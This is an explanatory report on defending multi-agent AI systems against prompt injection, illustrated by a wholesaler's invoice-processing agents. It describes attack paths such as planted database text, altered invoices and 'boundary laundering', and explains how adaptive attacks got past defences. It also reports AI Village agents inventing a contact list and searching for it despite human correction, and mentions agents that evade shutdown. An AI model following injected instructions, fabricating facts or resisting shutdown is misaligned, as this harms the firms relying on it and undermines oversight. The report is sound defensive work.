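Protecting each agent separately can still leave the whole system open to attack. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An attacker had planted text in the database, and the notification agent also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

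The database agent and the orchestrator had followed their plans exactly. But the orchestrator put the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, which treated everything from the orchestrator as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data shape another agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can use tool results in the instructions they write for each other.

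Multi-CaMeL, a proposed remedy, gives agents two channels for communicating with each other. One carries instructions, such as "compare this invoice with the order", and the other carries values, such as the account number. The receiving agent plans using only the instructions. Program code rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Each value keeps its labels when it passes between agents.

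The researchers tested the three arrangements on 949 attack cases for each model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Very few attacks got past CaMeL in the individual agents, and boundary laundering explained all of them. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed in advance, so this does not show that it is immune. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large competition in which adaptive attackers beat every frontier model tested.

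In a separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding the second channel lowered it by only another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the strongest models. Most of the loss therefore came from fixing the plan in advance. Some tasks failed because a result showed that they needed a step missing from the plan. In others, an agent returned data for the wrong period and the program continued anyway. At the wholesaler, the same fault could cause the program to match an invoice to the wrong delivery.

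*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that firms can lose less useful work by confining sensitive tools to particular agents.

Two limits matter for the wholesaler. The experiments used no policies on data values, so the zeros do not measure protection against a false account number. Multi-CaMeL also covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent. It has not yet been extended to shared memory, such as the wholesaler's invoice records.

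### Over-blocking and adaptive trust boundaries

A defence over-blocks when it rejects information that the task needs. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a restaurant table using login details stored in a file. A defence that relies only on the user's request cannot verify those details, so it blocks the booking.

Older benchmarks did not reveal much of this problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on changing tasks in which outside content often contains instructions the agent needs. Nearly all the defences that had been almost perfect on earlier tests performed poorly on it. Zhang and Lu ran several defences on AgentDyn and on the older AgentDojo. These are their results for GPT-4o, in percent.

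| Defence | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: harmless tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 37.8 |
| CaMeL | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PIGuard (filters suspicious text) | 49.3 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| AuthGraph | 76.0 | 1.0 | 51.0 | 2.0 |
| ATrust | 79.1 | 1.2 | 63.3 | 4.4 |

ATrust, Zhang and Lu's own design, moves the trust boundary as the task proceeds. At the start it trusts only the user's request. After each tool call, a small model trained for this step splits the result into pieces and marks which are relevant to the task. The relevant pieces become trusted, and the model uses them to assess the next result. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, trusting only the user's request throughout raised the share of successful attacks from 3.6% to 14.0%.

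ATrust completed more AgentDyn tasks than AuthGraph but let through about twice as many attacks. It was also less effective against attacks aimed directly at it, two of which succeeded in 8.3% and 12.1% of cases with GPT-4o-mini.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in many defences. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% succeeded once the attacks adapted to it. Five defences had nearly stopped the fixed attacks, but only Progent, which restricts tool calls to those the user's request implies, remained effective against the adapted ones. Attacks worked best when the user let the document determine what the agent should do. An employee at the wholesaler would therefore be safer asking an agent to match an invoice to its order than to deal with an email.

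An adaptive boundary is poorly suited to stopping the altered invoice. A supplier's account number is relevant to paying that supplier, so ATrust would probably let the false one through. The wholesaler could use such a system for comparing product catalogues, where over-blocking is a nuisance and mistakes do little harm, but should keep a fixed rule for bank details.

*APPA* (2026) takes another approach to over-blocking. The agent creates a temporary copy of itself to handle untrusted data, and the copy can return only an answer in a fixed form. The original agent's state stays clean, so the agent can continue its other work. In the tests, agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in any of the 1,320 protected runs.

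### Separate memories, source labels and expiry

The wholesaler could give each agent its own memory instead of one shared set of invoice records, and let only named fields pass between agents. The purchasing agent would receive an amount and an account number, but no summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent that several others can call should not carry its conversation history from one caller to the next, because the history may contain untrusted text.

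Stored entries also need labels. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a source and a trust level to each piece of content that enters an agent's context. By default, tool outputs and retrieved documents receive low trust, while messages from other agents receive medium trust. These defaults could recreate boundary laundering at the wholesaler. An email would enter with low trust, but the mail reader's summary of it would reach the purchasing agent with medium trust. The summary should keep the email's label. Writes to memory should also be checked. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists both memory updates and tool calls among the things untrusted data should not influence without permission.

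Lin and colleagues' system issues permissions that expire after a set time or number of uses. The wholesaler could treat unconfirmed claims similarly, deleting a note about a new bank account after a week unless an employee had confirmed it. That would stop only delayed attacks that took longer than a week. Every copy or summary of the note would also need the same expiry date, or the claim could remain after the original was deleted.

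### Monitoring the message graph

Some defences map agents as points and the messages between them as links, then monitor the pattern for signs that something harmful is spreading. SAIGuard, which Yang and colleagues review, predicts how a message would change the receiving agent and can stop it before delivery.

A monitor attached to one agent can examine that agent's exchanges closely but misses anything that spans several agents, shared memory or a long period. At the wholesaler, a monitor on the purchasing agent would record a plausible request to update a supplier, but not that the account number had come from an email or that a payment followed. A central monitor could connect these events, but it often relies on less detailed logs. It also gathers confidential information in one place, which makes it a valuable target.

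Even a central monitor would miss data passed through the invoice records if it logged only messages. The altered invoice also follows almost the same path as a genuine one. The main difference is one change to the supplier file, so logging every write to that file would help more than looking for unusual traffic.

### Closing whole paths

Yang and colleagues describe a defence by answering five questions about it. The table applies them to a mail reader without tools.

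| Part | Question | Mail reader without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which attack path should it interrupt? | Instructions in an email that lead the mail reader to call a tool |
| Observation | What does it need to see? | Nothing, because it does not depend on detecting an attack |
| Intervention | What does it change, and when? | It removes the mail reader's tools before any mail arrives |
| Trust boundary | What must remain trustworthy? | The program that passes the mail reader's output to other agents |
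| Recovery | What can it repair after a failure? | Nothing |

The defence blocks one path, but the false account number can still reach the supplier file through the invoice record. Blocking one step does not protect a system if an attacker can get the same result by another route, a problem Yang and colleagues found across the research.

They also found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention. Revoking an agent's authority does not undo what the agent has done with it. Cutting a link between agents does not remove false information that has passed between them, and detecting an attack does not repair the records it changed.

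### Recovering from a false supplier record

Suppose the purchasing agent accepted the new account number and nobody noticed for three weeks. The number is now in the supplier file, two invoice records, a pending payment and every backup since the change. Shared memory also contains a note that the firm accepts new bank details by email. Yang and colleagues say that recovery means finding everything derived from the original compromise, revoking the authority gained through it, repairing the stored information and checking the result. The wholesaler would need to take the following steps.

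1. **Stop further damage.** The office manager suspends the bank key and the purchasing agent's permission to edit the supplier file.
2. **Find the copies.** Searching for the account number finds the file, the invoice records and the waiting payment, but not the note, which does not contain the number. Finding the note requires a log of which entries the agents used to create others.
3. **Revoke approvals.** The manager cancels the waiting payment and withdraws every approval that relied on the false number.
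4. **Repair the records.** The correct account number has to come from the signed contract or a call to the supplier. Restoring the whole system from a backup made before the change would also erase three weeks of genuine orders and stock counts.
5. **Test the repair.** The firm runs the altered invoice through a copy of the system with the bank disconnected, and checks that no agent requests a transfer to the fraudster.

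The manager should also call the bank at once, because repairing the records does not bring back the money. Lin and colleagues' system saves regular checkpoints and returns to an earlier one when it detects an attack. This works well if detection takes minutes. After three weeks, the firm would have to repair individual entries, and without source labels it might never know whether it had found all the bad ones.

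### The five agents redrawn

The wholesaler could combine a reader without tools, a fixed plan and source labels. Its invoices all need the same checks, so a developer can write the plan once.

| Part | What reaches it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, now ordinary code | Yes or no answers from the checks | Run the same plan for every invoice |
| Mail reader | One outside document at a time | Fill in fixed fields, labelled as coming from outside |
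| Stock agent | Order number, stock database, quantities from delivery notes | Report whether the goods arrived, correct stock counts |
| Purchasing agent | Invoice fields, orders, a read-only supplier file | Report whether price, quantity and account agree, place orders employees request |
| Payments agent, now ordinary code | Amount from the order, account number from the supplier file | Pay up to €5,000 to an account an employee has confirmed |

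Delivery notes and price lists also come from outsiders, so the mail reader extracts their figures too. Only three of the five parts still use a language model.

The genuine invoice for €4,800 passes through as before. With the altered invoice, the mail reader copies the fraudster's account number into its field, and the purchasing agent reports a mismatch. The plan then allows only one action, holding the invoice for the office manager. Only the mail reader receives the fraudster's explanation.

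Under strict tracking, even the genuine payment would break this design's rules, because an email influenced whether it went ahead. The firm would have to make one deliberate exception, allowing a matching invoice to release a payment to a confirmed account. A fraudster could also waste the manager's time by repeatedly sending mismatched invoices. The purchasing agent can no longer notice suspicious wording in covering messages, because it never sees them.

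Employees would have to take back several jobs:

- changing a supplier's bank account, address or terms
- handling part deliveries, credit notes, price changes and invoices that cover several orders
- answering suppliers' questions, since the mail reader can no longer send mail
- acting on requests in emails, such as a supplier's request to postpone a delivery
- deciding unusual cases, because the agents no longer share notes on how the firm handled earlier ones

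The amount of extra work depends on how many invoices match their orders exactly. The wholesaler could count the exact matches among last year's invoices before it changes anything.

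## What a small firm controls and what its suppliers control

The redesigned invoice system needs changes that the wholesaler cannot make alone. If the wholesaler rents its agents, the software provider decides whether the agent that reads mail can run without tools and whether stored entries are labeled with their source. The bank decides what a payment key can do, and a packaging supplier decides whether a person or an agent writes its emails.

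### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two agents in the system share. Each tier keeps the risks of the one before and adds new ones.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | New failures | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Misread handovers, spreading errors, false agreement, data leaking between users | That organisation |
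| Federated governance | Several organisations share agreed rules | Terms with conflicting meanings, bad-faith bargaining, price collusion, unauthorised deals | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared rules and systems |
| Open environments | No common authority | Fake identities, compromised public tools, rigged reputation scores, agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown | Each organisation for its own agents; the rest needs collective action |

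Failures in the first tier can persist even though one operator has access to everything in it. In AI Village, a public experiment with agents that share files and a chat, an agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, while looking for the list, created an empty file with a matching name, which the others took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. The search ended when a person stepped in.

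In the second tier, no single organisation can undo a mistake. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 by mistake, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The buyer now depends on the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have helped, but only the marketplace could provide one. Each side also has only its own half of the log.

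In the third tier, nobody vouches for the other party. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile, and either restricting the firm's own agent to a narrow job or adopting voluntary identity standards. Technical standards for identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents the way Let's Encrypt issues free security certificates to websites.

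### Where the wholesaler's agents belong

The wholesaler's five agents are in the first tier even if a vendor runs them, because Reid and colleagues count a vendor-run agent as deployed jointly by the vendor and its customer. This classification describes authority over the system, which may not include access to its settings. The wholesaler may have the right to demand that its agents have separate memories but be unable to turn that setting on itself.

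The wholesaler's accounting software might also gain an agent that reads invoice records and suggests corrections, perhaps through an ordinary update, since suppliers are adding agents to everyday office products. If the agent works only on the wholesaler's books and only for the wholesaler, it belongs in the first tier. If it also exchanges information with other customers' agents under the vendor's terms, it moves the system into the second tier. The wholesaler would probably have to read those terms to find out whether it does.

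The packaging supplier's sales agent belongs in the second tier if it negotiates under a trading agreement or a marketplace's rules. If a sales agent contacts the wholesaler without either, the system is in the third tier.

The wholesaler could move into a higher tier without deciding to. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human suppliers changes when a supplier starts using an agent, and the emails may look the same. This would hardly affect a mail reader that only fills in fixed fields, but a purchasing agent that answered the emails would be negotiating prices with another agent, which nobody had tested.

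A free connector can have the same effect. If the purchasing agent gets market prices from a community-run MCP server, it depends on a tool whose operator has no obligation to the wholesaler. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. The rise suggests that less human work goes into each tool, though it does not mean that the tools are malicious.

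### What MCP requires

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). A server connected to the wholesaler's stock database could therefore comply with the specification and still answer requests from anyone able to reach it.

Servers that do use authorisation over the web face stricter rules. The client, the connector inside the agent's application, must state which server it wants a token for and send the token with every request. The server must refuse tokens that are invalid, expired or meant for another server, and must never pass a token on to another service. A token for the stock database should therefore not work at the bank. Model Context Protocol's July announcement adds that a client's own credentials work only with the authorisation server that issued them.

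Permissions can still grow over time. When a token lacks a permission, the server can refuse the request and specify what is missing. The client then requests a new token with that permission and its earlier ones. This avoids repeated logins, but a purchasing agent that once needed to edit the supplier file could keep that permission for later tasks.

The July version also changed how servers keep information between requests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that a server now gives the client a reference, which the agent sends back as an ordinary tool argument. A misleading document can influence an agent's arguments, so the server should check each time that the caller is allowed to use that reference.

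The specification does not cover how an authorisation server works internally, so the software provider or contractor has to decide which permissions each agent gets. This decision can involve several parties, since one deployment may span multiple systems and organisations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*).

### What A2A requires

A2A reached version 1.0.1 in May 2026, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). Unlike MCP, A2A requires an authorisation check on every operation. Each agent's developer decides what the check allows.

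Proof of identity is weaker, because the A2A specification lets providers sign their agent cards but does not require it. It recommends that clients verify a signature before trusting a card. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes fake cards that copy a trusted one and change only the address to which other agents send work. The wholesaler could detect this change by checking a signature, but could not learn from it whether the organisation behind the card is honest. A2A also has no standard registry for looking up a supplier's agent.

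An agent that lacks authority can pause its task and request authorisation. Agents can pass the request up a chain until it reaches a person. AGNTCY notes that the standard does not define what the resulting approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. The working draft says that the pause itself authorises nothing, and that agents must not assume an approval covers later messages about the same task.

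A2A requests also have no field for the operation the sender wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from free text. A policy check between two agents therefore could not reliably recognise a request to change a supplier's bank account. An MCP request includes the name of the tool it calls, so the tool is a better place for the wholesaler's check.

AGNTCY offers an identity service for agents, so it has an interest in pointing out these gaps, but it quotes the specification section by section. Its service can require a person's approval before an agent uses a particular tool, but does not yet issue approvals tied to a single task.

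| Question | MCP, July 2026 | A2A, version 1.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does every connection need authorisation? | No, it is optional | Yes, on every operation |
| Who decides what a caller may do? | Whoever runs the authorisation server | The developer of the receiving agent |
| Does the request name the action? | Yes, as a tool name | No |
| What does an approval cover? | The permissions listed for the token | Undefined |

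A supplier that advertises support for either protocol has therefore said little about security. The wholesaler should ask whether authorisation is turned on, which permissions each agent's token carries, and whether the product verifies signed cards. It should also ask which version the product uses, because Ghumare reports that A2A's JavaScript software reached 1.0 four months after the specification did.

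### Who can carry out each measure

Most of the containment measures discussed so far need someone other than the wholesaler to build or configure them.

| Who can act | Measures |
|---|---|
| The firm | Call suppliers about new bank details, set payment limits and approved payees at the bank, choose which agents to connect |
| The software provider | Put policy checks in front of tools, separate agents' memories, label sources, log changes to stored records |
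| The IT contractor | Create a separate account for each agent, keep backups out of agents' reach, list connected services, revoke stolen tokens |
| No one yet | Issue widely trusted agent identities, define an approval for one task that works across firms, stop a failure that spreads across platforms |

The wholesaler has the most influence over its provider before signing a contract. It could ask the provider to demonstrate that the system holds a payment when an invoice arrives with a changed account number. Seeing the agent's instructions would not be enough to confirm that the system has a policy check.

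The firm's own measures still work when the provider's fail. If the bank accepts only payees an employee has confirmed, an altered invoice cannot redirect the money, whatever the agents do. This works only if the limit applies to the payments agent's key as well as to employees' logins.

An IT contractor can do much of the remaining work but becomes a weak point if one administrator account controls everything. The wholesaler also needs to know who can revoke a provider's tokens at the weekend, because thefts like the one from Salesloft Drift can happen outside office hours.

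Reid and colleagues point out that no organisation collects reports of the subtler failures that firms discover internally. A small firm therefore cannot look up how often a provider's agents have approved a false invoice.

### What protection costs

A professional risk assessment based on NIST's framework costs a small organisation $15,000 to $50,000, according to Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They cite no source where they give this range.

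The price range of $15,000 to $50,000 looks too high for a firm with 15 employees, unless a commercial assessment includes far more work than the assessments in the paper's own experiment. Three certified practitioners each took about 16 hours to assess a health data company of that size. For 16 hours of work, $15,000 is roughly $940 an hour, and $50,000 is more than $3,100 an hour.

Gupta and colleagues built six agents that completed the assessment in under 15 minutes and covered 12 of the 13 risks the practitioners had identified. The agents worked from a questionnaire, so they could not inspect the server room or test the company's systems, which is how two of the practitioners found problems.

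The study's cost estimates for security fixes are even less reliable, because one of the agents produced them. It estimated $3,000 to $6,000 for a consultant to write a security policy, up to $500 a year for multi-factor authentication, and $10,000 to $20,000 for software that detects attacks on the firm's computers. During the same assessment, the system invented seven identifiers for security controls, which an automatic check caught. A small firm should get quotes before using these figures in a budget.

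All these prices are for ordinary security, not for securing agents. Some measures against the altered invoice cost very little. If the wholesaler has 200 suppliers and one in ten changes banks each year, a 15-minute call to each one that changes takes five hours a year in total. A policy check may be a setting in a product the firm already rents, or it may need custom code and a developer to maintain it.

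### Whether official guidance fits a small firm

Reid and colleagues refer organisations to guidance on agents from OWASP, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Many of their own recommendations draw on these guides and on NIST's playbook for AI risk. Much of the advice would benefit a firm with 20 employees, but it often assumes staff that such a firm lacks.

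| Advice | Whom it assumes | What the wholesaler could do |
|---|---|---|
| Manage agents in the existing identity system (IMDA) | An identity administrator | Have the contractor create one account per agent |
| Check authority at every privileged action (OWASP) | A developer who can change the software | Choose a product that does this |
| Inject faults and measure whether the system recovers (NIST) | Testers with a copy of the system | Ask the provider to run false invoices with the bank disconnected |
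| Track reviewers' workload and how many planted errors they catch (Reid and colleagues) | A team of reviewers | Limit daily approval requests and occasionally plant a false one |

The Australian-led guidance has the same difficulty, because someone has to create, store and replace the separate keys it recommends for each agent.

The small company in Gupta and colleagues' case study had nobody responsible for security and rated its own maturity at 2 out of 10. It had no monitoring or incident plan and had never tested its backups. It also had no list of its computers and software, so it could not have followed Metin and colleagues' advice to add agents' tools to the firm's list of assets. The practitioners thought the agents' 90-day repair plan was optimistic for a company without IT staff or a security budget.

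This is one company, and others may be better prepared. It needed a short list of tasks showing who was responsible for each, including those that fell to suppliers. A high score for a framework's coverage of threats would not have helped it.

### What EU law leaves with the firm

A firm that rents an agent from a supplier keeps its own legal duties. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm that decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller". It must choose suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees of data protection, sign a data-processing contract with them, and protect the data in proportion to the risk. A supplier that discovers a breach must tell the firm without undue delay. The firm has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

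The EU's AI Act calls a business that uses an AI system a "deployer". Most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or judging a person's creditworthiness. For these uses, the firm must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The high-risk rules take effect in stages. The Act does not list matching suppliers' invoices to orders as a high-risk use, but the wholesaler could take on these duties if it had an agent sort job applications.

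If an agent pays €4,650 to a fraudster, who bears the loss depends mainly on payment law and on the firm's contracts with its bank and its software provider. Neither of the other two laws settles the question.

### One agent, several or a fixed workflow

The simplest way to avoid failures between agents is to use at most one. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to consider a fixed workflow before building an autonomous agent. They also describe risk assessors who refuse to approve broad agents because nobody can list everything they might do. Organisations usually respond by narrowing the agent's actions until they can assess it. A small firm has no risk assessor, so it has even more reason to prefer a system with few enough possible actions to list on one page.

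The wholesaler has little reason to choose several agents for their performance. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, agents under an orchestrator did about as well as a single agent on common office tasks. More agents can also need more computing capacity. Gupta and colleagues' six-agent system failed in all 30 runs on a smaller graphics card, where the model's context window held only 4,096 tokens. Single-agent runs on the same card always finished, but they had a shorter task, and a firm that rents a current model would be unlikely to have such a small context window.

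Gupta and colleagues used several agents because a single model contradicted itself in long assessments. It rated a threat as highly likely in one place and called the related weakness adequately mitigated in another. They judged that dividing the work among six agents improved the results, but they based this on their experience during development, not on a controlled comparison. The division did not isolate the agents, because all six could read and write the same shared memory.

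Security is a better reason to use several agents, because each can have its own privileges. The agent that reads suppliers' mail, for example, does not need access to the firm's bank account. This separation protects the firm only if program code limits what the agents can pass to each other. In AppOmni's test of ServiceNow, separating the agents' privileges gave no protection.

Separate privileges do not always require separate agents, though. Routine invoices follow the same steps each time, so the wholesaler would lose little by handling them with a fixed workflow, in which a model only fills in a form and ordinary code does the rest.

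A single agent makes sense when its tools can do little harm, for example when it answers employees' questions from a read-only copy of the stock database. Several agents are easier to justify when the steps are hard to predict and the privileges must be kept separate. For example, one agent could search suppliers' websites for a replacement for a discontinued product without being able to order anything. It would pass a product number, price and quantity to a purchasing agent, which could order only from suppliers an employee had already approved.
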